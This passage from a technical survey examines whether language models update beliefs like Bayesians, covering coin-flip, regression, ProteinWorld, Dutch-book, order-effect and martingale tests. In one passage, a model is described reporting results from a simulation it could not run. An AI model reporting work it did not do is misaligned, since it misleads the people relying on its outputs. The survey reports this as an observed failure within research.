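| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 | – | – |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models broadly follow Bayesian updates, that most errors come from poor priors, and that the discount is slight. The shape of the curves fits, sometimes almost perfectly. But "slight" seems wrong for a rule that can retain at most about eleven flips' worth of evidence, and two or less in half of the models, because a model with that limit never becomes confident about a coin, however many flips are in the prompt.

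The forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found may still be Bayesian, because the coin did change and a Bayesian who expected changes would forget too. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the method to a loaded die and to the mean of a Gaussian. They again found a discount factor below 1 for every model, and it was lower after instruction tuning, whereas Gupta and colleagues had found the opposite effect of tuning in Mistral-7B. But they also changed the source halfway, so their results are ambiguous in the same way. The two papers differ on the role of attention, the weights that a transformer places on earlier tokens. Gupta and colleagues found no correlation between attention and the quality of the prediction. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past evidence and distance from the discounted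 rule in one model, although they describe the two as decoupled in their introduction.

Samanta and colleagues gave seven instruction-tuned models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of a coin with a fixed bias of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' predictions moved too far towards 0 or 1 when the Bayesian prediction stayed moderate. The prompt stated the running totals, so counting cannot have been the difficulty. The error also depended on how the flips were grouped. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average error was 0.264 when each message contained one flip and 0.153 when each contained ten. Samanta and colleagues call the earlier agreement with Bayes "highly circumstantial", which is fair on this evidence.

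The overshoot may come from the prompt, which told the model to predict the next flip by answering with a letter. For a coin that lands heads three times in four, the best single guess is always heads, so a probability near 1 may reflect a choice of answer and be poor evidence of the implied posterior. A prompt that only asks for a continuation avoids this problem.

### Why four flips tell more than 256

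The revised *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* uses bare sequences of symbols, with no question and no chat formatting. Its Bayesian reference for coins sets $a = b = 1/2$, known as the Jeffreys prior, and its reference for four-way data adds one half to each of the four counts. With 256 examples in the prompt, the extra log loss was:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
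| Coin | 0.020 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Four categories | 0.039 bits | 0.022 bits |

These numbers are small, but a predictor that uses only the most recent flips could match them. For a moderately biased coin, using only the last 30 of the 256 flips increases the log loss by roughly 0.020 bits, and using only the last 50 increases it by 0.011 bits.

The researchers also applied a floor before scoring. They mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the model's $m$ candidate probabilities:

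$$q_\lambda(x) = (1-\lambda)\,q(x) + \frac{\lambda}{m}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

For a coin, neither side's probability can then fall below 0.005. Without a floor, one near-zero probability on a possible outcome can dominate the average, and a zero makes it infinite. The floor can add at most 0.0145 bits to the divergence, but it can remove far more. If the exact probability of tails is 0.01 and the model gives it one in a million, the divergence is 0.119 bits without the floor and 0.003 with it. The table therefore describes slightly adjusted probabilities for each model, and it would largely miss overconfidence of this kind.

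A bigger problem is that the Bayesian prediction and its obvious non-Bayesian rival, the observed frequency, are almost identical after 256 examples. If three quarters of the flips were heads, the Bayesian answer after four flips is 0.70 and the frequency is 0.75. After 256 flips they differ by 0.001, so any predictor that converges on the frequency will look Bayesian.

With small samples the two come apart, most sharply when every flip so far has landed the same way and the frequency gives the other side a probability of zero. This happened in 52% of the four-flip prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B on coins, the comparison came out as follows, in bits:

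| Flips in the prompt | Distance from the Bayesian answer | How much closer to it than to the frequency | How much closer to it than to add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.134 | 0.017 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

These distances are not comparable with the 0.020 bits above, because they were computed with the model's distribution first in the KL divergence and its predictions averaged over several orders of the flips. With four categories and a single example, the margin over the frequency was 3.3 bits for the 7B model and 3.8 bits for the 14B model.

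The last column compares two Bayesian predictors with different priors, not a Bayesian predictor with a second rival. Add-one smoothing predicts $(h+1)/(n+2)$, the posterior predictive under a uniform prior. The margins are small and sometimes change sign for other models and tasks, which suggests only that the model's implied prior lies somewhere near both of these.

That leaves the raw frequency as the only non-Bayesian alternative for coins, and it is a weak one. Any rule that still gives tails some probability after four heads in a row will beat it. A discounted rule like the one Gupta and colleagues fitted would be a much harder test, but the averaged predictions can't be used for it, because averaging over orders puts every flip in a recent position some of the time.

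The regression experiments do better. Here the prompt is a list of digit pairs, $x$ and $y$, generated from a noisy straight line, followed by a new $x$. The rival fits a line by least squares and treats it as exact. Its central prediction is the same as the Bayesian one, but it allows only for the noise variance $\sigma^2$, whereas the Bayesian also allows for uncertainty about the line:

$$\text{predictive variance} = \sigma^2 + x_\star^{\top}\Sigma_n x_\star$$

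The second term, in which $\Sigma_n$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the line, is large when there are few examples or when the new input lies far from the old ones. After four pairs, Qwen2.5-7B was 0.77 bits from the Bayesian answer and 1.43 bits from the least-squares one, and it was closer to the Bayesian answer in 95% of prompts. The spread of its predictions also rose and fell with the Bayesian spread from question to question, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83 across models and settings. This is the best evidence in the set, since a model that only widened its predictions by a fixed amount would also be closer to the Bayesian answer, but its spread would not track the Bayesian spread. Still, 0.77 bits is far from a match, and the distance was 0.13 bits even with 100 pairs.

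The form of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked whether $y$ would exceed a threshold and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", those probabilities did not match the calculated ones.

### Sudden switches in binary sequences

A sequence of heads and tails may come from flipping a coin or from following a rule, such as repeating heads, tails, tails. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024) gave such sequences to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models and asked them either to continue the sequence or to judge whether a random process had produced it. When the sequences were short, the models produced random-looking flips or answered "random" with high confidence. Past some length, which varied with the pattern, they switched sharply to repeating the pattern or answering "non-random".

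Bigelow and colleagues interpret the sharp switch as Bayesian model selection, in which the prediction comes from the single most probable hypothesis. A posterior predictive instead uses a weighted average over hypotheses, which they expect to produce gradual change.

However, ordinary averaging can also produce a sharp switch. A repeating pattern gives each correct flip a probability of 1, while a fair coin gives it 1/2, so every flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favour. If the pattern starts with a prior of one in a million, its posterior probability is about 10% after 17 flips, 50% after 20 and 90% after 23, a rise that looks almost vertical on a plot of 100 flips. The sharp curves are therefore consistent with both versions of the Bayesian account, selection and averaging. Distinguishing them would require measurements at each flip around the switch, where averaging predicts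 intermediate values and strict selection predicts a jump.

A Bayesian account fits the simulated coin flips less well. When told to simulate a coin with a given bias, GPT-3.5 roughly matched the average but avoided long runs, as people do in the gambler's fallacy. A rule that favors whichever outcome was less frequent in the last five flips reproduced this better than independent flips did, though it did not capture the model's tendency to repeat certain longer sequences. A Bayesian who accepted the bias stated in the prompt would generate independent flips, which would not show this pattern.

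### Whether the network uses the counts

For a coin with an unknown but fixed bias, the numbers of heads and tails contain all the information from past flips that helps predict the next one. A network that computes the posterior predictive has to compute these counts or something equivalent, and researchers can look for this inside the network.

A probe is a simple regression used to recover a quantity from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. In the revised *LLMs are Bayesian* paper, linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B explained 99.98% of the variance in the number of ones and the length of the sequence. They explained less of the variance in the observed frequency, 90% for Qwen and 78% for Llama, although the frequency is closer to what is needed for the prediction. A probe shows only that the information is present, and the network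 might not use it.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses particular dimensions of its activations to make predictions. The researchers took pairs of prompts with different counts and copied four dimensions of the activations from one prompt's run into the other's. They then measured how far the prediction moved towards that of the first prompt, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way). Copying the learned dimensions scored 0.88 at layer 24 and 0.85 at layer 26, while copying the same number of random dimensions scored about −0.05.

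So those four dimensions do drive the prediction, but it is less clear whether they hold the counts. Both layers are near the end of a 28-layer network, and the researchers found the dimensions by comparing runs with different counts, which also lead to different predictions. The copied part may therefore contain an already computed prediction of the next symbol instead of the counts. Even if it does contain the counts, using them does not make a network Bayesian, because a prediction based on raw frequency uses them too.

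### Equal predictions, unequal evidence

Two models can agree on the next flip and then diverge after seeing it, because the same prediction can rest on different amounts of evidence. Under a uniform prior, someone who has seen one head in two flips and someone who has seen 20 in 40 both predict 0.5. After one more head, the first moves to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. None of the comparisons of single predictions above can detect this difference.

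Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measure the missing quantity. They call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To find the weight, they prepare prompts with different proportions of heads, $\pi$, append $m$ new flips with a proportion $\kappa$, and fit

$$p = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

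The coefficient $a$ shows how much the old evidence still counts, and $S$ how much the new evidence does. A Bayesian who has seen $n$ old flips, and whose prior is worth $w_0$ flips, has

$$a = \frac{n}{w_0+n+m}, \qquad S = \frac{m}{w_0+n+m}$$

so $w = n$. The strength of the prior cancels. This makes the test unusually hard to escape, since nobody can explain away a wrong weight by choosing different values of $a$ and $b$ in the coin formula.

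The models weighted the flips incorrectly. Judging by next-token probabilities, a written-out record of 64 flips counted for only 17 flips in Llama-3.1-8B, between 3 and 7 in Qwen3-8B, and about a third of its length in Qwen3.8-27B. This resembles the forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found, but forgetting cannot fully explain the results. When the 16 new flips continued the line of the old record instead of starting a new line, they had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B's prediction, even though they were the most recent evidence in the prompt.

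Li and colleagues also asked models for estimates, such as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, based on either a full record of tosses or a summary giving only the counts. A Bayesian would treat the two as the same evidence. They picked cases where the record and the summary led to nearly equal estimates, then added the same 16 flips to both. In four of six models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the estimate based on the record. In a fifth model, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. Nine open models with up to 397 billion parameters treated 64 flips as equivalent to between 20 and 53 flips when given a record, and between 9 and 151 when given a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

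They explain this by saying that the models work out each prediction afresh from the text, without keeping a tally, and recover only part of the evidence. To support this, they copied activations from the end of a 64-flip record into an 8-flip one. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shorter record was then worth about 2 flips of evidence, compared with 21 for the longer one. The result is compatible with the patching experiment, which changed only the current prediction and did not test whether the evidence carried over to later ones.

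Writing down the counts fixes much of the problem. When three of the open models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts and added the new ones. They then weighted 64 earlier flips as 58 to 67 flips, whether they saw a summary or a full record. When they miscounted, their answers reflected the wrong count. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the record of the same flips. Writing before answering can therefore make a model look Bayesian when its direct predictions are not, so researchers should state whether their test allowed it.

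### Beyond coins and small models

Coins, dice and noisy lines are toy problems, chosen because a formula gives the exact posterior. Most prompts have no such formula. Most of these experiments also used open models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, partly because the method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold or return only in part.

Ozelim and Zenil listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language, gave shorter programs a higher prior, and calculated exact posteriors over a hidden program's output. They tested 105 model set-ups, including frontier systems. The best answered 92% of queries correctly, but token probabilities were available for only 46 models, and for 45 of these they were further from the exact posterior than a rule that assigns equal probability to 0, 1 and "end" at every step.

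The prompts never mentioned the programming language or the prior, so the models may have been updating well from different assumptions. Ozelim and Zenil added a check that works for any prior. A Bayesian whose prior gives the true program a probability of $p$ can lose at most $\log_2(1/p)$ bits in total while predicting its output. In 86.7% of 23,998 sequences, the models lost more than 10 bits. They could be Bayesian on those sequences only if their prior gave the true program a probability below 1 in 1,024. The sequences were at most nine steps long, which is too short to rule out such a prior.

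## How to test the beliefs a model states

Many commercial services withhold token probabilities, so researchers often ask a model how likely something is. The model's written answer, its stated belief, can differ from its token probabilities even if the researchers measured both correctly.

### What a written probability measures

Suppose someone asks a model for the chance of rain and it writes "0.7", which is its stated belief. The token probability of that answer is how likely the model was to write "0.7" rather than, say, "0.6". It could be 95% even though the answer expresses doubt about the rain. To get a token probability comparable to the stated belief, an experimenter would ask whether it will rain and read the probability the model assigns to "Yes". Nothing in the way a network computes its answers forces that probability to match the number it states.

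The probabilities a model writes out are also coarse. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) collected 13,056 probabilities per model in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, and every model that wrote its probabilities out used fewer than 100 distinct values. Weak evidence that should move a belief from 0.70 to 0.71 may therefore leave the written number unchanged or push it to 0.75.

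A model's predictions may also differ from what it can put into words. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) asked models to predict values of an unknown function. Even without data, some models' predictions followed a clear trend, such as a straight line, but the models could not always describe it. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how far models defer to their users, uses "belief" only for the probabilities that a model gives when prompted, and does not assume that they match an internal state. This convention is sensible, but it means that tests of stated beliefs cannot establish what happens inside the network.

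Reasoning before answering changes what a test measures, as it did when models wrote out their counts of coin flips. A model that answers directly has only the few forward passes (runs of the network, each producing one token) needed to write the number. If it reasons first, it can write down a prior and some likelihoods, multiply them, and copy the result into its answer. It has then applied Bayes' rule in text, but it may still update quite differently within a forward pass.

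### Dutch books

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first checked whether stated probabilities obey the basic rules of probability. They used the Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair according to someone's own probabilities but together guarantee that person a loss.

The idea treats a probability as a price. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.6 should be willing to pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Suppose that exactly one of two outcomes must occur, and the person gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Both tickets together cost 1.1, and exactly one of them pays out:

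$$\text{payoff} = 1 - (0.6 + 0.5) = -0.1$$

The person loses 0.1 whatever happens. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, the person would lose by selling both tickets.

Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct gave exactly these numbers in separate chats. It put the chance that a Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election at 60%, and the chance that a candidate who is not a Democrat will win at 50%. Filbry and colleagues tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each, using questions from a forecasting benchmark and their own variations. These are some of the answers that Gemini-2.5-Pro gave in separate chats:

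| Rule | Events | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026; it does not | 35% and 88% |
| A narrower event is no more probable than a broader one | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026; at least 75% | 60% and 80% |
| Rewording makes no difference | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027; a death toll of four figures | 3% and 10% |

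Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B broke most of the rules in more than half of the scenarios when each question had its own chat. All three did much better when the questions followed one another in a single chat. Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma failed only one scenario in 30.

The separate-chat test is harsh. It counts any deviation as a failure, even answers of 0.50 and 0.51 for the same event, although the models sampled their answers with some randomness. Also, in one pair of supposedly equivalent questions, one asks whether courts will "block" a set of postal voting restrictions and the other asks whether courts will "strike down" the same restrictions, but a court can block restrictions without striking them down.

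The tests are also lenient in one way, since a model that answered 0.5 to every question would pass all of them. In a single chat, a model can see its earlier answer and subtract it from 1. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules but lack a persistent representation that would keep separate chats consistent. This seems right, but consistency with a number already in the prompt is weak evidence of a stable belief. Consistency may even make answers worse. When Lei and Cooper had models predict many points of a function in one answer instead of separately, the predictions became more coherent but less faithful to the data.

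None of these questions gives the model new evidence, so passing the tests shows that its numbers could be probabilities but doesn't show how they change when evidence arrives.

### Guessing animals and invented proteins

To test updating, Filbry and colleagues used two games in which a model gathers evidence step by step. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify a hidden animal from yes-or-no answers. Nobody has an exact likelihood for every question about every animal, so they built the reference posterior from the model's own judgments. They asked the model how probable each answer would be, taken separately, for each candidate animal, then multiplied these likelihoods and gave all candidates the same prior. They compared this posterior with the model's judgments of how well each animal fitted all the answers at once.

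Suppose, with invented numbers, that an otter and a beaver are the remaining candidates after two questions. The model assigns the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 if the animal is an otter, and 0.9 and 0.2 if it is a beaver. The products are 0.72 and 0.18, so the otter's posterior should be 0.8. But if the model also judges that the otter fits both answers with probability 0.9 and the beaver with probability 0.6, the implied posterior for the otter is 0.6. These judgments are inconsistent, but the test doesn't show which of them is wrong.

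ProteinWorld lets us check a model's stated beliefs against a posterior calculated from the prompt alone. Each of its five worlds contains eight fictional proteins and six possible experiments. The prompt states the prior, the distribution of every measurable attribute for every protein, and the results so far. Because the proteins are invented, the model cannot have memorised the posterior.

In a small example with four equally probable proteins, an experiment returned a value of −1.47. One protein, Xylocorein, has values centred on −0.78 with a variance of 0.43, which gives this result a probability density of 0.354. For another, Nebulase, the centre is 0.94 and the variance 0.81, and the density is only 0.012. The densities for the other two are practically zero. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore

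$$\frac{0.354}{0.354 + 0.012} \approx 0.967$$

Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B answered 0.643 for Xylocorein and 0.357 for Nebulase. It ranked the proteins correctly, but its odds were less than 2 to 1 when the evidence supported about 29 to 1. With reasoning, it wrote out the densities and gave 0.967 and 0.033, the exact answer.

This example is typical of the full experiment of 40 runs per game. Filbry and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, two Gemma-4 models and Qwen-3.6-35B without reasoning. In both games, the KL divergence from the reference posterior became large after a few pieces of evidence. The newer models often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while the older ones did little better than chance. A Bayesian agent that chose its own questions and experiments ended with at least 30 percentage points more probability on the correct answer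 than any of the five models.

Reasoning greatly improved the three models that support it. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their KL divergence stayed near zero regardless of the number of experiments, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian agent. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut short when the model ran out of space to reason. The gains were smaller in 20 Questions, although Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

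The 20 Questions comparison used token probabilities for models that answered directly but stated probabilities for models that reasoned, so some of the improvement could come from the change of measurement. ProteinWorld's result is more convincing because it used stated probabilities in both cases.

### When the sum is too hard to do in words

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another in ways that leave the posterior without an exact formula. The usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random samples and averages them. Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini-2.5-Pro. After two experiments on four equally probable proteins, it answered as follows, where the KL divergences are calculated from the rounded probabilities:

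| Condition | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 | 1.1 |
| Reasoning, told not to simulate | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning and code | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 | 0.001 |
| Reference | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 | – |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but then reported results from a simulation it could not run. When the prompt ruled out simulation, it replaced distributions with their averages and wrongly gave two proteins zero probability. These zeros produced the largest divergence in the table because the experimenters raised them only to one in a million before scoring. With access to Python, Gemini wrote a correct simulation, and across the full set of runs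 it performed about as well as the Bayesian agent. Gemma-4-31B did not make up a simulation; it identified that it could not run code and used an approximation from the start.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that current models with suitable tools can already carry out complex belief updates in science. Their results support this for problems with a stated prior and likelihoods, but ordinary demonstrations include neither, so a model that learns from them has to supply both. ProteinWorld therefore provides little evidence about whether a model has an implied posterior over latent tasks. The poor results without reasoning are more relevant to that question than the good results with it.

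### Posteriors that contradict their own premises

A stated posterior can also be checked against the same model's stated prior and likelihoods. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, did this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, collecting 420 responses from each. A man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that one of the two, for example the man, had performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses of that person's gender perform surgery. If it was the man, Bayes' rule requires

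$$\frac{P(\text{man is the doctor} \mid \text{surgery})}{P(\text{man is the nurse} \mid \text{surgery})} = \frac{P(\text{man is the doctor})}{P(\text{man is the nurse})} \times \frac{P(\text{surgery} \mid \text{male doctor})}{P(\text{surgery} \mid \text{male nurse})}$$

In at least 99% of trials, the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, which implies a 100% probability that the person who operated was the doctor. When Claude gave the likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were 100%. When it gave the likelihoods last, its median posterior was 95%, which contradicts the likelihoods it then stated. GPT-4o showed a similar effect, and people in an earlier study showed a smaller one.

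Vitali and Banaji still regard both models as close to optimal, and a gap of five percentage points is small in practice. The zeros may be rounded. For example, if 20% of doctors and 1% of nurses performed surgery, even odds would become 20 to 1, or about 95%. But question order matters in such a test, because a model that states the likelihoods first has them in its prompt when it states the posterior.

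Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured the same kind of mismatch for several ways of asking a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation from the model's own numbers. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' stated assumptions about the world are wrong. Even a correct application of Bayes' rule gives a bad posterior if the likelihoods are bad.

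However, according to *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, models' estimates for a whole population often differ from the weighted average of their estimates for its parts, and the weighted average is more accurate. So either the direct answer or the one assembled from smaller judgments can be the better guide to what a model has learned.

A related check, which needs no likelihoods, is whether the model's prior equals the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each result is. If a medical test comes back positive half the time, and a model puts the risk of disease at 0.6 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one, its estimate before the test should be 0.4. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a test of this kind, but notes that a decision maker can act on its stated beliefs even if they are incoherent. Failing the test therefore does not show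 that a model's stated beliefs are unrelated to its actions.

There is some evidence that consistency improves with scale. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that among models that have only been pretrained, larger and more capable ones update more coherently. Samanta and colleagues also found that larger models accumulated evidence better over a conversation, but their updates only occasionally matched the exact posterior.

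### Evidence in a different order

A Bayesian's final belief depends on what the evidence is, and on its order only if the order itself is informative. Igoe and colleagues tested this on biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain kind of cell, using up to 16 results from related experiments. They measured how far each result moved a stated probability from $p_{k-1}$ to $p_k$ in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which ten decibans multiply the odds by ten:

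$$w_k = 10\log_{10}\frac{p_k/(1-p_k)}{p_{k-1}/(1-p_{k-1})}$$

When they rearranged the same results, earlier ones tended to count for more. The bias was largest, at 1.01 decibans, in a version of the Qwen3 model that they had trained to output a probability directly instead of writing it. A bias of this size multiplies the odds by about 1.26, which moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.56. This version also made the most accurate forecasts of the three they trained, so accuracy doesn't guarantee that order has no effect. Reasoning reduced the bias by about half a deciban.

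The size of the updates was a bigger problem. Untrained Qwen3, answering without reasoning, updated about eight times as far as the outcomes justified. When it multiplied the odds by ten, the evidence justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also updated too far, though less severely. But Gemma-4-31B updated much too little in the worked ProteinWorld example, so no single correction will fix stated beliefs on every task.

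Igoe and colleagues also compared the effect of presenting a supporting and a refuting result together to the sum of their separate effects. For untrained Qwen3 without reasoning, the two differed by 7.54 decibans. This difference is harder to interpret, because the effects have to add up only if the results are independent once the truth of the hypothesis is known. Two experiments on similar drugs may well not be independent. The test that changes only the order of the results does not need this assumption.

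The order of evidence also appears to affect models' verdicts. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) split trials from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, into pieces of evidence and revealed them over three rounds to a model acting as the court. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, convicted more often when the strongest evidence of guilt came first, even when prompted to update as a Bayesian would.

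Only the third round, when all the evidence was out, gives a fair comparison of the two orders. The most striking numbers come from the first round, when GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of cases with the damaging evidence first and in 21.9% with it last. They do not show an order effect, because the model had seen different evidence in the two conditions. A verdict also exaggerates small differences in belief, because a move from 0.49 to 0.51 can turn an acquittal into a conviction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that order affects these models, but a poor measure of how much it changes their beliefs.

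Lei and Cooper found order effects in token probabilities too, so the problem isn't limited to written numbers. When they revealed the same points of a function in different orders, the models' final predictions and confidence could differ. They also ran a Gaussian process with fixed settings, a standard statistical method, and it always ended in the same state regardless of order.

### Training models to update

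If models do not update their beliefs correctly by default, researchers can try to teach them. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) used a task with five rounds. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three new flights and then sees which one the user preferred. The assistant must infer how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

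Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant and another on the flights that users preferred. The Bayesian assistant's early recommendations are often wrong, but they are the best guesses the evidence allows. Training on the assistant's recommendations worked better, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that models can apply the skill they learn to new domains.

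Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, then examined these models at three levels: the recommendation itself, the probabilities over the three flights, and the beliefs about the user. They used token probabilities for the flights and linear probes for the beliefs, and did not ask the models to state any probabilities. Their main results are for Gemma-2 9B:

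| Level | Measure | Trained on the Bayesian's recommendations | Trained on users' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | Share of recommendations that match the Bayesian's | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Choice policy | KL divergence from the Bayesian's probabilities, when the recommendations match | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Beliefs | KL divergence from the Bayesian's beliefs after four rounds | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Even the better model's probabilities need a caveat, because its training examples were single recommendations, which reward a model for putting all its probability on one flight. The trained models concentrated their probability more than the Bayesian did, and Tsvilodub and colleagues sharpened the Bayesian's probabilities before making this comparison.

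They also shuffled the evidence from the first four rounds. Neither trained model's accuracy changed significantly, as expected under Bayes' rule. But shuffling could change many individual recommendations without changing average accuracy, so this result alone doesn't establish order invariance. They report that the decoded beliefs were also insensitive to order, which strengthens the case for it.

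To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers overwrote part of the network's activations with a pattern representing a different preference. The Bayesian-trained model's recommendations followed the new belief with an accuracy of 0.77, while the other model scored 0.52, close to chance. When the researchers restricted attention so that the Bayesian-trained model had to pass a running belief from round to round, the share of its recommendations that matched the Bayesian's fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When the model could only gather evidence from all rounds at once, the share fell only to 0.68. This suggests that even a model trained to be Bayesian largely recomputes its answer from the whole prompt, as Li, Wu and colleagues found for ordinary models and coin flips.

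None of this shows that the original model was Bayesian. Before training, its recommendations matched the Bayesian's at close to the chance rate of one in three, and the probes found no sign of the relevant beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model expresses information it already encodes, but their probes give this little support for the flight task. The probes don't rule it out either, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

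The work on persuasion games gives another reason for caution, because Cheng and colleagues trained small models to follow non-Bayesian rules as well. One was Grether's model, which raises the prior and the likelihood to chosen powers:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)^{\beta}\,P(T)^{\alpha}$$

Setting both powers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to 1 gives Bayes' rule. A small $\alpha$ gives the prior too little weight, and a large $\beta$ gives the evidence too much. On non-Bayesian rules with settings outside the training range, the average distance between Llama-3.1-8B's posterior and the one the rule required fell from 0.237 to 0.175. If similar training can teach a model a deliberately incorrect update rule, success with Bayesian teaching shows only that a model can learn Bayesian updating, not that it already updated that way.

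## How to test whether predictions are coherent

Comparing a model with an exact posterior requires a prior, and most prompts do not specify one. Coherence tests avoid this by comparing a model's predictions with one another. The main test checks the martingale property, which requires predictions to stay the same on average when data the model has generated itself are added to the prompt.

### The martingale property

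A model produces imagined data by sampling an item from its own predictions, adding it to the prompt, and repeating. Given $n$ observed items, the martingale property is

$$P(Z_{n+1}=z \mid z_1,\ldots,z_n) = P(Z_{n+k}=z \mid z_1,\ldots,z_n)$$

for every $k$ and every value $z$. The left side is the prediction for the next item. The right side is the prediction for an item further ahead, averaged over everything the model might generate in between.

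Take the coin that landed heads seven times in ten flips. Under the uniform prior, the prediction for heads is 8/12. If the predictor now imagines one more flip, heads comes up with probability 8/12 and raises the next prediction to 9/13, while tails lowers it to 8/13. On average, the prediction has not moved:

$$\frac{8}{12}\cdot\frac{9}{13} + \frac{4}{12}\cdot\frac{8}{13} = \frac{8}{12}$$

The upward and downward changes in the prediction must cancel on average, because an imagined flip comes from the predictor's own probabilities and so adds no information about the coin.

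A rule might give heads a probability of 0.8 after heads and 0.5 after tails. If the last flip was heads, the prediction is 0.8. After one imagined flip, the average prediction is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.74$. After a second, it falls to 0.722, and with more it settles near 0.714, even though the coin has not actually been flipped again. Falck and colleagues classify such drift as a kind of hallucination and object that the model is creating knowledge out of nothing.

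The property also applies to stated beliefs. The medical-test example above is a one-step case, because the estimate before the test had to equal the average of the estimates after it. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning. A model's starting belief should not predict which way its belief will change as it reasons, so regressing the change on the starting belief should give a slope of zero. If a model tends to move from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.2 to 0.1, the slope is one third. The paper calls this pattern belief entrenchment. Random error in the starting belief lowers the slope, though, so a slope near zero could hide some entrenchment.

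### Why passing proves less than failing

An exchangeable predictor always has the martingale property. Because order makes no difference, swapping item $n+1$ with item $n+k$ leaves the joint probability unchanged, so the two items must have the same distribution given the first $n$. A model that violates the property is therefore not exchangeable, so it cannot be a Bayesian predictor that treats the data as independent draws from one latent task.

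The converse fails. Suppose that a predictor moves a tenth of the way towards each new flip, so that a prediction of $p$ becomes $0.9p + 0.1$ after heads and $0.9p$ after tails. Its average after an imagined flip is

$$p\,(0.9p + 0.1) + (1-p)(0.9p) = p$$

This predictor passes, yet the order of the flips affects its predictions. If the probability of heads starts at 0.5, heads then tails gives 0.495, while tails then heads gives 0.505. The discounted rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted to their coin experiments also passes, because the size of each step depends only on the number of flips so far. A model can therefore forget most of its evidence and still have the martingale property.

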